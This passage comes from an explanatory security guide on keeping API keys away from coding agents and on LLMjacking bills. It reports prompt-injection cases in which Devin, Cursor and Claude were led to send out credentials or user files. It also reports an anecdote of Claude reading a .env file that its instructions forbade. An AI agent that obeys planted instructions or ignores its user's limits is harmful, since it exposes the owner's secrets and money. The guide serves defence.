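None of these steps checks whether a program needs the key. Trend Micro's *Analyzing hidden danger of environment variables for keeping secrets* notes that the same copying happens inside a container. If Mara passes the key to a container as an environment variable, every program that starts there inherits it.

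Removing the key at step 3 helps but may not be enough, because programs under the same user account can often read one another's variables. A hostile script without its own copy might find the key in the harness that started it or in another open terminal. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes this problem on the company's build machines, where every program can see the secrets in variables and configuration files. A sandbox can hide other programs only from the programs that run inside it.

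### Why developers still do it

Environment variables replaced the worse practice of writing keys into the source code. A key in the code goes to everyone who gets a copy of the repository, and it stays in the history after someone deletes the line. The "Twelve-Factor App", an influential set of rules for building web software, recommended storing configuration in the environment instead, so that the same code could use a test key on a laptop and a real one on a server. According to Trend Micro's *Unleashing Chaos*, the spread of containers strengthened this habit.

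On a laptop, a `.env` file usually sets the variables, which puts the keys back on the disk in plain text. eve.gd's *Claude Code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026) describes a colleague whose project instructions told Claude not to read this file. Claude read it anyway, so its contents went to the model provider's servers. This is a single anecdote, but it fits the earlier point that instructions only influence the model.

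A secrets manager stores keys in encrypted form and controls who can fetch them, but this solves only part of the problem. In an example from Bitwarden, an agent maintains a script that needs an OpenAI key and a database address. The secrets manager supplies both as environment variables when the script runs. This is better than a `.env` file because the account that fetches the secrets can get only those two, and the owner can revoke the account's access. But the script still receives the real values, and the agent can edit the script. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that injecting a stored secret into the environment "still exposes it to agent-generated code".

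The products also encourage developers to keep keys in environment variables. According to Listen Labs' *We lied to our Claude Code agent*, Anthropic's kit for building agents read its key from the environment because Anthropic had designed it for local development. Even Docker, whose sandbox has a safer way to store keys, tells Codex users they can export the key in their shell instead.

### Two agents that sent out their variables

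Devin has a built-in secrets store, but it gives the secrets to the agent as environment variables. In April 2025, Rehberger planted instructions in GitHub issues and web pages and got Devin to send the variables out through its shell, its browser and an image in its chat window. When a command failed, Devin corrected it and tried again. In one test, it pasted access tokens for Jira and Slack into a stranger's website, according to Embrace The Red.

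One route, a link in a Slack message, would have leaked the secret only if a user clicked it. Slack normally fetches a preview of any link, which would have sent the data out automatically, but Cognition seems to have turned previews off for Devin's messages. Closing routes one at a time is a weak defense when the agent has a shell and an open network connection.

*Stealing Environment Keys from Cursor IDE with a Malicious README* (Odson and Morris, 2026) describes a similar test by 0DIN. The user pointed Cursor at a public repository whose README contained planted instructions, presented as a way to fix an error. Cursor listed the environment variables, picked out an API key and sent it to the researchers' server. The attack needed no hostile package, because Cursor's ordinary terminal access was enough.

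Cursor was supposed to ask before running new commands, but it sometimes ran simple commands through PowerShell, the Windows shell. A user who had chosen to always allow one of those simple commands had in effect allowed everything PowerShell can do. Odson and Morris think many users have an always-allow rule like this, but they don't report how many do or how often the attack worked. With a narrower rule, Cursor would have asked for permission again. Starting Cursor from a terminal without the API key would have left this attack nothing to steal.

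### Secrets in automated build systems

An automated build system runs scripts on a temporary machine whenever something happens in a repository, such as a code change or a new issue. Many projects now run a coding agent there to sort bug reports or review changes. Anyone can open an issue on a public repository, so the agent can end up reading text written by strangers while it runs on a machine that often holds keys for publishing and deploying the software.

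Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in agentic world* (2026) describes a flaw in the version of Claude Code for GitHub's build system. Anthropic had removed secrets from the environment of shell commands and sandboxed those commands. But the file-reading tool ran inside the harness, which still had the Anthropic API key in its environment. A planted instruction could get Claude to read the key, and GitHub's scanner for leaked keys didn't catch it as it left. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in version 2.1.128.

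At the Black Hat conference in August, the security company Novee presented flaws in agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Novee found the flaws in the vendors' own repositories, where the agents ran in default configurations, and that a single GitHub issue could start an attack. Novee researcher Elad Meged, who gave the talk, chose these vendors so that nobody could say the victims didn't understand agents, according to notes by Arent, who attended.

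Two vendor advisories that credit Novee show what can go wrong:

- **Gemini CLI:** in unattended runs, it automatically trusted settings and variables from the project folder, even when a stranger had supplied the project. In the mode that approves every action, it also ignored the limits in narrow allow-rules, so a rule for one harmless command permitted any command. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. Google fixed both problems in version 0.39.1, but a build that pins an older version doesn't get the fix.
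- **Claude Code:** its web-reading tool had advance approval to visit Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish files. A hijacked session could use those visits to leak files or environment variables. Standard automatic updates delivered the fix, according to the advisory text on GitLab. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* lists versions up to 2.1.162 as affected.

Red Hat gives the Claude Code flaw a preliminary severity score of 5.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database gives it 9.1, partly because the two disagree about how hard the attack is. An owner with valuable keys on the build machine shouldn't wait for them to agree before acting.

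Microsoft recommends that a build job never combine all three of untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. A job that sorts public bug reports has to read strangers' text and post its results, so it must run without access to secrets.

GitHub's Agentic Workflows service keeps keys out of the agent's reach. The agent runs in a container without the model key, which sits in a separate proxy. Another trusted container holds the credentials for tools. After the agent finishes, ordinary code checks its proposed comments and code changes for secrets before anything appears in public.

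### Keys saved in settings files

When a user tells Claude Code to always allow a command, it saves the whole command, including any API key in it, to a settings file in the project. *37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config* (Christian, 2026) describes finding 37 saved entries with credentials while fixing an unrelated setting, six of which needed immediate replacement.

These files can then end up in published software. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* checked about 46,500 new or updated npm packages and found Claude Code's local settings file in 428 of them. About one in 13 of those files contained credentials (33 files in 30 packages). The credentials included GitHub and npm access tokens, which an attacker could use to publish malicious versions of someone's software. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries*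 calls all the credentials live, but Lakera also counted logins for test accounts, so some were probably worthless.

A developer can fix this in a minute by adding the `.claude/` folder to `.npmignore` and `.gitignore`, then running `npm pack --dry-run` to list the files that the next release would include. This only prevents publication, so the developer should also delete any saved rule that contains a key. If a key has already been published, Lakera advises treating it as stolen from that moment, because old versions and copies remain available.

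### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What hostile code can take | What remains exposed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing variables before launch | Nothing from its own variables | Keys in files, and sometimes in the harness | Programs that need the keys fail |
| Credential proxy | A placeholder | Whatever the proxy lets the agent do | Setting up certificates and connections |
| Short-lived credentials | An access token that soon expires | Immediate misuse | The service has to support them |
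| Restricted keys | A key with few rights | Anything those rights allow | Someone has to work out which rights the job needs |
| A separate key for each agent | A working key | Theft itself | More keys to manage |

**Removing variables** is the quickest improvement. The simplest method is to start the agent from a terminal that never had the keys. Codex can also filter what it passes on, as Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Secrets Defence*, explains:

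```toml
[shell_environment_policy]
inherit = "core"
```

With this setting, the programs Codex starts receive only basic variables such as the home folder and the search path for commands. Codex can instead pass on every variable except those whose names match a list, but then a key with an unexpected name gets through. In Claude Code, turning on `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` removes credentials from the commands it starts. The GitHub version turns this on automatically when people without write access can trigger the agent.

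Keeping keys from the agent is a problem when the code under test needs one. Codex's cloud version removes secrets after setup but keeps ordinary variables for the whole task, according to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*. In *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a question on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes a program that calls several language models whenever it runs, so it needs the keys after setup. Moving the keys to ordinary variables would make the program work, but would also expose them to the agent.

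**A credential proxy** can meet that need. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes one that runs on the developer's computer, outside the agent's sandbox:

1. A program in the sandbox sends a request to, say, OpenAI. Where the key would normally be, it has only a placeholder.
2. The proxy checks whether the owner has stored a credential for that destination.
3. It fetches the real key from the computer's password store, puts it in the request and forwards it.

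ZenML demonstrates the same process with log entries from both ends of a request, which left the agent's container without a key and arrived at a test wiki with one. OpenAI's hosted agent environments similarly use "vault credentials" to keep the real values outside the sandbox.

Encryption complicates this setup because a proxy can't add a key to a request it can't read. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic, and the programs in the sandbox have to trust its certificate. Anthropic describes two ways to avoid this. Claude Code can send its own model requests to the proxy unencrypted, through the `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` setting. For other services, the agent can call a tool that runs outside the sandbox and makes the authenticated request. Some programs ignore proxy settings and try to connect directly, so a team can expect a few failures in the first week.

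A proxy also needs careful configuration. Docker makes stored secrets available to every local sandbox unless the owner limits them to one, and an optional setting for sign-ins puts the real access token inside the sandbox. If the proxy gets keys by running a helper program on the host, that program has to be stored where the agent can't edit it. Otherwise, the agent could change what runs outside the sandbox. Services also occasionally repeat a key in an error message. Docker masks the key in some cases but says it can't catch every form.

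The proxy should also control which keys the agent can use. *How we contain Claude across products* describes an attack on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. A planted file contained the attacker's Anthropic key, and Claude used that key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The network allowlist permitted the upload because it went to Anthropic. Anthropic's proxy now rejects any credential except the one issued for that session.

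**Short-lived credentials** reduce what a thief gains. A build system can use workload identity federation, in which the machine proves which job it is running and receives temporary access instead of storing a permanent key. GitHub supports this for Claude and Gemini in its agent workflows, but lists only API keys for Codex. On a developer's machine, 1Password can issue credentials to Codex when a task needs them, according to *Secure your Codex workflows without exposing secrets* (1P_Blake, 2026), a post by the company's community manager. An access token that expires in an hour is little use to someone who finds it the next day. The short expiry doesn't stop code that uses the token within seconds, or code that stays on the machine and collects each new one.

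Replacing long-lived keys on a schedule has a similar but much weaker effect. If Mara changes a key every 90 days and a theft is equally likely on any day, the thief has an average of 45 days to use it. Regular replacement mainly limits the damage from old, forgotten copies, and it gives her practice at changing a key quickly.

**Restricted keys** limit what a thief can do. OpenAI gives the machine running an agent's code a key that can only connect that machine to its service, while the more powerful application key stays off that machine. It also recommends a separate project for each application. Some services let the owner restrict a key to certain network addresses, which blocks a thief who copies it to another computer. This works well for a server with a fixed address but is awkward for a laptop that moves between networks, and it doesn't stop hostile code from using the key on the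 same machine.

**A separate key for each agent** makes misuse easier to notice and stop. Microsoft recommends one key per environment and workflow, with alerts for new network addresses, sudden increases in traffic or services the job has never used. With a shared key, a strange request could have come from any of several programs, and cancelling the key would stop all of them.

For most developers, it is probably best to remove the variables first and then restrict or replace the keys. The proxy is worth the extra work for the few services the agent has to use.

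### Five credentials before and after

Suppose Mara has five credentials on her laptop and starts Claude Code from her usual terminal, with no sandbox. She then moves the agent to a Docker sandbox that shares only the shop's project folder and uses Docker's credential proxy.

| Credential | Before | After | What a hijacked agent can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model API key | A variable in her terminal, shared by all her projects | A new key for this agent alone, in the laptop's password store, behind the proxy | Run models at her expense |
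| GitHub access token | A variable, with access to all her repositories | A replacement limited to the shop's repository, behind the proxy | Read and change that repository |
| npm access token for publishing | A file in her home folder | Removed; she signs in when she publishes | Nothing with this credential |
| Cloud administrator's key | A file in her home folder | Replaced with a temporary sign-in from her own terminal | Nothing with this credential |
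| Password for the live database | The project's `.env` file | Stored only on the shop's server; the agent has a test database with made-up data | Read or delete the test data |

A hostile install script could have copied all five credentials before the change. Now it can copy only the test database's password, though it can still use two of the others through the proxy. Mara also has to cancel the old keys, because copies may remain in her command history or in a saved allow-rule.

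Removing credentials is safer than trusting the agent not to read them. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt included ordinary setup steps along with instructions to read the employee's saved cloud credentials and send them out. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, a classifier had no basis for flagging it. The prompt would have failed if Claude had been unable to access the credentials file.

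The inventory covers only programs inside the sandbox. A malicious editor plug-in or a package that Mara installs in her own terminal still runs under her normal account. The password store gives her some protection there because it controls which applications can read the keys. On a Linux machine without a password store, Docker saves the keys in an ordinary file that any program under her account can read.

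### A hijacked agent can still spend through a proxy

A proxy prevents the key from being copied, but it doesn't check why the agent is making a request. If planted text leads Claude to run expensive model requests all night, the proxy adds Mara's key to each one and the provider charges her. Docker's handling of SSH keys, which developers use to log in to servers and to GitHub, has the same limit. Programs in the sandbox can request a signature without seeing the private key, so hostile code can't copy the key but can still use it to change Mara's code.

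This is still much better than having the key stolen. A thief with a copy can spend from any computer until someone cancels the key, even if Mara's laptop is off. Misuse through the proxy stops when she shuts down the sandbox, and the proxy's log shows where the requests came from. A proxy can also limit how many requests it forwards, and Anthropic names LiteLLM as one that does. But the agent's normal work takes many requests, and a limit high enough to allow them will also let a hijacked agent spend a fair amount, so Mara still needs a spending cap at the provider.

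### Checking the setup with a decoy key

A decoy key is a made-up value that no service accepts, so nothing happens if it leaks. Mara can test the variable filter and the proxy separately.

To test the filter, she runs `export DECOY_API_KEY="decoy-4817-shop"` in a terminal and starts the agent from the same terminal. She then asks it to run `printenv DECOY_API_KEY`, which should print nothing. She repeats the test with a name such as `SHOP_SETTING`, because a filter that matches "KEY" in the name would miss it. She should also run the test through any added tool that can run commands, since some of these run outside the sandbox.

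For the proxy, she needs two test servers that she controls and that the sandbox can reach.

1. Before creating a sandbox, she stores the decoy on her laptop and ties it to the first server. With Docker, the command is `sbx secret set-custom --host staging.shop.example --env SHOP_DECOY --header X-Decoy`. It asks for the value, which keeps the decoy out of her command history.
2. In the new sandbox, she asks the agent to run `printenv SHOP_DECOY`. It should print a placeholder. If it prints the decoy, a real key would be exposed in the same way.
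3. She asks the agent to run `curl -H "X-Decoy: $SHOP_DECOY" https://staging.shop.example`. The server's log should show the real decoy, which confirms that the proxy made the swap.
4. She asks for the same request to the second server. Its log should show only the placeholder. If the decoy arrives there, the proxy is sending her credentials to sites she didn't choose.
5. She searches the project folder, the agent's settings and its saved conversations for `decoy-4817`. Any match shows a place where a real key could end up, and perhaps be published.

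She should repeat both tests after updating the harness or adding a tool, because the Claude Code flaw that Microsoft found came from a tool that the existing protection didn't cover.

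## How a stolen API key becomes a large bill

In the last step of Mara's story, a thief runs up her bill with the stolen key. This is called LLMjacking, or "AI token jacking" by Unit 42, the incident-response team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. One three-person firm in Mexico that usually spent $180 a month was billed more than $82,000 after two days.

### Why thieves want model keys

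Someone who steals a model API key can immediately use it to run expensive models or sell the access to someone else.

Unit 42 points out that the usual billing arrangements help the thief. Providers generally charge for use after the fact, so the account owner may not notice the theft until the invoice arrives. Many also set no limit on an account's token use, because customers with unpredictable workloads don't want interruptions.

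Criminals who break into cloud accounts have often used them to mine cryptocurrency, which costs the victim money gradually. LLMjacking "can generate large spikes in fraudulent cloud charges in a matter of hours", according to a Google report quoted in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026).

Without a spending limit, the loss is the hourly spending multiplied by the hours until someone stops it. The Mexican firm's account ran up about $1,715 an hour on average. Google has seen charges of more than $100,000 in a day, or over $4,100 an hour. If Mara slept for eight hours, the lower rate would cost her about $13,700 and the higher one about $33,300.

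Thieves also have many keys available. Okta, a company that sells login security, examined data that criminals gave away as a free sample on 2 August 2026. The data came from 5,871 computers infected with infostealers, a type of malware that copies saved passwords and keys. Okta found 24 working API keys for Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter. It also found login sessions, including 164 unexpired ones for Anthropic. A thief who copies a session can often use the account without a password.

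Researchers at Stony Brook University left working keys for Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Anthropic in 300 decoy software packages on public registries to see what happens to a key after it leaks (described in Heaton, 2026, *Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key*). A bot tested one of the Amazon keys within eight seconds. The OpenAI keys sat unused for weeks, and then someone spent the balance in less than a day. The researchers think that thieves check such keys, resell them and hold them until a buyer wants them. So if Mara finds that she exposed a key last month, she still needs to cancel it, even if it has cost her nothing.

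All the AI keys that thieves drained had unrestricted permissions. This supports the earlier advice to restrict keys, although Heaton doesn't say how many restricted keys were in the test.

### The resale market

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking*, published on 2 November 2026 with Google's incident responders at Mandiant, describes how criminals divide the work. Some break into accounts and collect credentials. Others run what Google calls "LLM mixers", services that pool stolen keys and sell cheap access to models. Unit 42 calls similar services "transfer stations".

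One such service charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models. It still makes money if a subscriber uses $1,000 worth in a month, because a victim is billed for that usage. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that this service shifted almost $1 million in model costs to a single company. The service would have needed the fees from roughly 16,000 monthly subscriptions to cover those costs itself.

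Google also describes an attacker who made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, an average of more than 17 a second. A service with many customers could easily reach that rate, but a single developer would not. The service has publicly admitted to outages, which Google thinks occur when victims notice the charges and cancel their keys. If so, the service needs a steady supply of new stolen keys.

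According to Unit 42, many buyers are developers who want cheaper access or live where providers restrict it. They may get a worse model than the one they paid for, and the operators may search their sessions for sensitive data. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) advises treating a price far below the provider's own as a warning sign. An employee who uses one of these services for work could be sending company code to criminals.

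Some thieves use the keys themselves. In October and early November 2026, Amazon watched criminals' agents contact decoy servers that it had set up to look like AI services. In the largest campaign, the criminals used stolen keys to pay for the models that ran their agents, and the agents searched for more keys. The agents rated keys that had been public for more than 30 days as low value, according to Heaton. That is somewhat reassuring about old leaks, but the weeks-long delay at Stony Brook suggests that other thieves are more patient.

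### A three-person firm in Mexico

On 11 and 12 February 2026, someone used the firm's Google Cloud key to generate text and images with Gemini 3 Pro. The Tom's Hardware article *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* puts the bill at $82,314.44 for 48 hours. At its usual rate, the firm would have taken 38 years to spend that much. One of its developers, who posted on Reddit as RatonVaquero, then deleted the key, turned off the Gemini services and reported the crime to the FBI.

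Nobody has publicly established how the thief got the key. Several Reddit users suspected a change in what Google's keys can do. For years, developers used these keys mainly to identify a project to services such as Google Maps, and often put them in public web pages. But if someone turns on the Gemini API in the same project, an existing key can also work for Gemini, and the owner is billed for its use. The security company Truffle Security scanned millions of websites and found 2,863 live keys of this kind, according to Briefly's *Dev stunned by 82k Gemini API key bill after theft*.

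Two customers on Google's developer forum blame this change for their bills. *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation* describes a Maps key that the customer made in 2018 and says never reached a live product. *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* concerns a $14,000 bill for a family tyre shop in Brazil. These are the customers' own accounts, but they describe the same mechanism that Truffle Security found. Anyone with an old Google Cloud project should check which services its keys can use before turning on Gemini there.

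### A forgotten app in Australia

In April 2026, Jesse Davies, an Australian AI consultant, went to bed with a A$10 budget on his Google Cloud account and woke up to a bill that reached A$25,672.86. He had been more careful than most. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* reports that he used a separate key for each project, separate billing accounts and two-factor authentication. He had built more than 120 applications in AI Studio, Google's tool for making apps with Gemini, according to Index.vn's *Setting a 200000 VND spending alert while asleep*.

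Davies says the attacker used his key without stealing it. Months earlier, he had published an app from AI Studio and left it online at a public address he hadn't shared. Someone found the address and sent about 60,000 requests, which cost an average of A$0.43 each. The app's container held the key in an environment variable, and Google's proxy added it to every request. A hijacked agent can misuse a credential proxy in the same way, but here anyone on the internet could use the proxy.

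The A$10 budget only triggered an alert. By the time Davies saw it, Google had charged about A$10,000 to his card, and another A$15,000 in charges appeared while he was talking to support. He later identified nine Google Cloud safety features, all off by default, that he thought should have prevented the attack.

### How an account's ceiling can rise during an attack

Davies's account also had a spending ceiling, separate from the budget alert. Google places Gemini customers in tiers with different ceilings and moves an account to a higher tier as its spending grows, including any spending by a thief. In March 2026, Google lowered the spending needed to move up and made the upgrades automatic, according to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs*.

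The published figures for these ceilings differ. Tom's Hardware says Davies started with a $2,000 limit, and that Google raised it to between $20,000 and $100,000 when he crossed a $1,000 threshold during the attack. The Register's *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* describes a user who expected a $250 cap to hold. The article says Google can raise such caps to $100,000 without asking once an account is more than a month old and has spent $1,000 in total.

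The two reports may describe customers who started in different tiers. It is also unclear whether Davies's limit was in US or Australian dollars, because the Tom's Hardware headline gives it as $1,400, roughly the US value of A$2,000. In either currency, if Google had enforced the original limit promptly, it would have kept his bill to about a tenth of its final size.

Suppose a thief spends on Mara's account at the Mexican rate of $1,715 an hour. A fixed $2,000 ceiling would stop the spending after about 70 minutes. But the account would reach $1,000 after 35 minutes, and if Google then raised the ceiling to $20,000, the thief could spend for almost 12 hours. If Mara had already spent most of that $1,000 herself, the account would qualify for the higher ceiling even sooner. So the ceiling shown on the billing page is useful only if Mara knows whether it can change without her approval.

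### Losses of up to $1 million

Mandiant responded to multiple LLMjacking incidents in 2026, at companies in finance, retail, technology and transport. Some organisations accumulated $1 million in charges before anyone cut off the access. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* says that costs can reach six figures in six minutes, but the published passages from Google's report support only the claim that charges can grow that large in hours or a day.

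According to David, the attackers most often got in with exposed or stolen cloud credentials. One group collected API keys from public code on GitHub and tested them with requests too small for the victim's monitoring to detect. Another used a cloud key that its owner had misconfigured. That group also set up a fake portal for AI users, where it persuaded people to paste in an access token from the real service, which let the attackers in without a password or a second login check.

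In several cases, attackers used a stolen cloud credential to turn on the AI service that produced the bill, which the victim had never activated. The administrator's key that Mara once kept in her home folder could have allowed this even if she had never paid for a model. Google therefore recommends treating any unauthorised activation of an AI service as a critical security incident, and Heaton suggests turning off AI services that an account doesn't need.

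In cases Unit 42 has handled, attackers found accidentally exposed credentials and connected them to a resale service within minutes. The charges reached nearly $1 million before the victims discovered and contained the problem. Unit 42 also names poisoned npm packages, like those in the Nx attack, as a source of keys for such services.

Unit 42 warns that a thief with a privileged developer account may be able to create new keys, remove billing limits and turn off usage alerts. An agent's credentials should therefore never include the right to change billing settings, because a hijacked agent could remove the limit before it started spending.

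Neither Google nor Unit 42 names the victims. The largest cases they report are similar in size and may overlap, so adding them could count the same loss twice.

### Who paid

| Case | Charges | How the attacker got access | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican firm | $82,314 | Unknown | Google held the firm responsible and had granted no reduction by 5 March 2026 |
| Jesse Davies | A$25,673 | A public app that used his key | Google waived the bill, and Davies got his card payments back |
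| Customer with a 2018 Maps key | $19,000 | The old key could run Gemini | Google collected from a reseller, which demanded the money from the customer |
| Brazilian tyre shop | $14,000 | An old Maps key could run Gemini | The family was asking for a refund and had disputed the charge with its bank |
| Unit 42's cases | Nearly $1 million | Credentials exposed by accident | The providers billed the victims; any later refunds are not public |
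| Google's cases | Up to $1 million | Mostly exposed or stolen cloud credentials | The providers billed the victims; any later refunds are not public |

A Google representative told the Mexican firm that Google had to charge for the use, citing its shared responsibility model, under which Google secures its platform and customers secure their keys and accounts. The firm said that paying even a third of the bill would bankrupt it. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reported that the firm's attempts to negotiate had not yet led to any adjustment of the bill. The final outcome is unclear.

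Davies did better, though he needed several days to reach a person in customer support. Mein-MMO's *He went to sleep normally* quotes him as saying that Google waived the full bill and that he got back about A$9,800, which the company had taken in five payments. Tom's Hardware reports that his bank returned the payments.

It is unclear why Google waived this bill and not the others. Davies had an unusually strong argument, because Google's own proxy had signed the requests and its rules had raised the spending limit. He had also attracted a lot of publicity, but so had the Mexican firm.

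A dispute can also involve other companies. The customer with the 2018 Maps key bought Google's services through a reseller, and Google took the $19,000 from the reseller's credit line while the customer was still contesting the bill. The reseller then insisted on a payment plan. After 60 days, the customer had received no refund.

Unit 42 says victims have "very little recourse" to recover such charges. Davies's experience suggests that may be a little too pessimistic, but Mara shouldn't count on a refund when deciding how much she can afford to lose. Okta reports that some providers now limit the damage by detecting this kind of abuse, logging the affected users out and removing their payment cards. Prepaid credits are also valuable to thieves, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lost about $600,000 of them.

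### How many of these bills began with an agent

The public reports on the Mexican, Australian, Unit 42 and Google cases don't trace any of the bills to a hijacked coding agent. The known causes include keys in public code, badly configured accounts, stolen logins and a forgotten app. The cases are good evidence of what a working key can cost its owner, but they don't show how often agents lose keys.

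Keys leaked in large numbers long before coding agents became common. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites GitGuardian's count of about 23.8 million secrets in code published on GitHub in 2024. That count covers many kinds of credentials, not just model keys. *Keys on Doormats* (2026), an academic study of live websites, found 1,748 valid keys to 14 popular services.

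Some evidence suggests that agents expose keys outside controlled tests. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found 572 strings that looked like API keys in public posts and comments by 101 agents. At least one had the format of an Anthropic key. But the format doesn't show that a key works, and the study doesn't link any of the strings to a bill. The published investigations of the Nx attack don't link the stolen OpenAI keys to a bill either.

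In *Unexpected Billing due to Infinite Loop Code Generated by Google AI Studio*, a user describes a bill caused by an agent's code rather than a thief. The user ran an app that Google's agent had written, and the app called Gemini in an endless loop.

The lack of a documented bill from a hijacked agent is only weak evidence that such bills are rare. A provider's log may show where the thief's requests came from, but it doesn't show how the thief got the key. Several weeks later, the owner may no longer have the agent's session or remember which page it read. If a web page led Mara's agent to leak her key, she might never find out, just as the Mexican firm apparently never learned how it lost its key.

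Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell security products or services. Unit 42's report ends with a list of Palo Alto Networks products, Okta sells protection for login sessions, and Heaton's consultancy offers to find clients' keys. Google sells security services and charges customers for model use, so it has an interest in how people divide the blame between providers and key owners. The Stony Brook experiment and the customers' accounts provide some support from people who don't sell protection.

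Incident responders mostly see the worst cases. A company that notices $300 of strange charges and cancels the key probably won't hire Mandiant, and a customer who gets a quick refund has little reason to post about it. So the published bills are probably much larger than the typical loss. They are still useful for choosing a spending limit, because the limit has to protect the owner in the worst case.

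## Setting spending limits that stop traffic

Davies's A$10 budget was only a spend alert. A hard spend limit would have made his loss much smaller. Providers often put both on the same settings page, next to other controls with similar names.

### Controls that are easy to confuse

| Control | What happens when spending or use reaches it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Spend alert | The provider sends a notice and keeps serving requests | The whole bill |
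| Hard spend limit, or cap | The provider refuses requests until the next month or until someone raises the limit | Charges during the delay before it takes effect |
| Prepaid balance without automatic reload | Every key that draws on the balance stops | A small overrun |
| Prepaid balance with automatic reload | The provider charges the card and keeps serving requests | Everything up to the reload limit, if there is one |
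| Rate limit | The provider refuses requests for a short time, then accepts them again | Steady spending all month |
| The provider's own ceiling | The provider stops the whole account | Often far more than the owner can afford |
| Budget inside the agent | The harness or proxy ends the run | Anything a thief does with a copy of the key |

A prepaid balance is the simplest hard stop. When the credit for Google's Gemini API runs out, all keys in all projects on the billing account stop working, according to Google's *Billing*. Billing delays can still push the balance below zero, in which case Google deducts the shortfall from the next purchase. Unused credit expires after a year and is normally non-refundable, which is another reason to keep the balance low.

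Automatic reload removes most of this protection. Suppose Mara tells Google to add $100 whenever her balance falls below $30. A thief spending at the Mexican firm's rate of about $1,715 an hour would trigger another payment every three and a half minutes. Google offers an optional monthly limit on these charges, and Mara should set it when she turns reload on.

The usage limit a provider sets mostly protects the provider. In *How to set organization usage limits?*, a new OpenAI customer describes setting a $10 budget and then finding, further down the page, a $100,000 usage limit that they couldn't lower.

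### What the providers offer in late 2026

| Provider | Hard limit the owner can set | Delay | Provider's own monthly ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | For the organisation or a project | "Not instantaneous"; no figure given | Depends on the account's tier |
| Google (Gemini API) | For a project | About ten minutes for the limit in AI Studio | $250, $2,000, or $20,000 to $100,000 and more |
| Anthropic | For the organisation or a workspace | No figure given | $500, $1,000 or $200,000; none for customers with individual terms |
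| Amazon Bedrock | For a project, but only for some customers; others have to build a block themselves | Up to a day for a block based on AWS Budgets | Token quotas per minute for each model |

In May 2024, **OpenAI** introduced monthly spending caps for projects. Willison, in *OpenAI*, quoted the settings page, which stated that requests beyond the cap "will be rejected". He was pleased that he could finally publish a demo without risking bankruptcy if it became popular. OpenAI later turned the caps into alerts. According to *Project limits not being respected*, OpenAI's support staff confirmed the change to a customer and admitted that the documentation was wrong.

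Customers disagree about when spending caps stopped working. In 2026, the customer who started *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing* reported that a project had spent $1,800 despite a $1,000 cap. That customer said caps had worked until five days earlier, while another user said there had been no caps for about a year.

By July 2026, OpenAI was documenting hard limits again. OpenAI's *Spend limits* explains that the amount entered becomes a hard limit only if the owner also turns on "Enforce a hard limit". Anyone who set a cap in 2024 should check whether that setting is on. OpenAI's *Spend Limit* shows that a single request with an administrator's key can delete the organisation's hard limit, so an agent should never have access to such a key.

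**Google** added project spending caps on 16 March 2026. Stephen and Babar (2026) report in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* that enforcement is delayed by about ten minutes and that users are responsible for any charges in that time. Batch jobs and agent sessions that are already running can push spending further over the cap.

Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a second kind of cap, which covers a single service in a single project. Google's models are available through both the Gemini API and its Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI), so a cap on one doesn't stop spending on the other. Customers who buy through a reseller can't use these caps, so the customer with the 2018 Maps key couldn't have used one.

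**Anthropic** lets owners set a spending limit for the whole organisation and lower ones for workspaces, which are divisions of an account with their own keys. Anthropic's *Rate limits* warns that a limit on the default workspace may miss some usage, including Claude Code sessions where a developer signs in with a Console account. An owner should also set the organisation's limit, because it covers all of that usage.

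The provider's ceiling is a poor substitute for either limit, because it can rise a lot. Anthropic's highest standard ceiling was $5,000 a month in December 2025, according to Classmethod's *I've summarized the concept of Claude API rate limits and spend limits*. It is now $200,000 a month.

**Amazon Bedrock**, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to models, has the weakest controls for most customers. Speed (2026), in *Bedrock and a hard place*, reports that a customer trying out Claude Opus ran up $30,141.33 in charges in April 2026 despite using AWS's Cost Anomaly Detection. That tool did not cover other companies' models, such as Claude, until 19 August, and it still only sends alerts (AWS, 2026).

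To stop the spending, customers can connect a budget to a small program that withdraws access to the models. AWS re:Post's *Governing Amazon Bedrock Costs* provides a template, but the budget relies on billing data that AWS promises to refresh only "at least once per day". AWS re:Post's *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock* describes a faster design for limits on individual users. The version that reads billing records costs about $3.50 a month to run and lags by about an hour. The version that reads request logs costs about $15.50 a month but works almost in real time, which seems well worth the extra $12.

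AWS now also offers some customers a true project spend limit. It comes with a new type of account, which ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) dates to 17 August.

### What the delay costs

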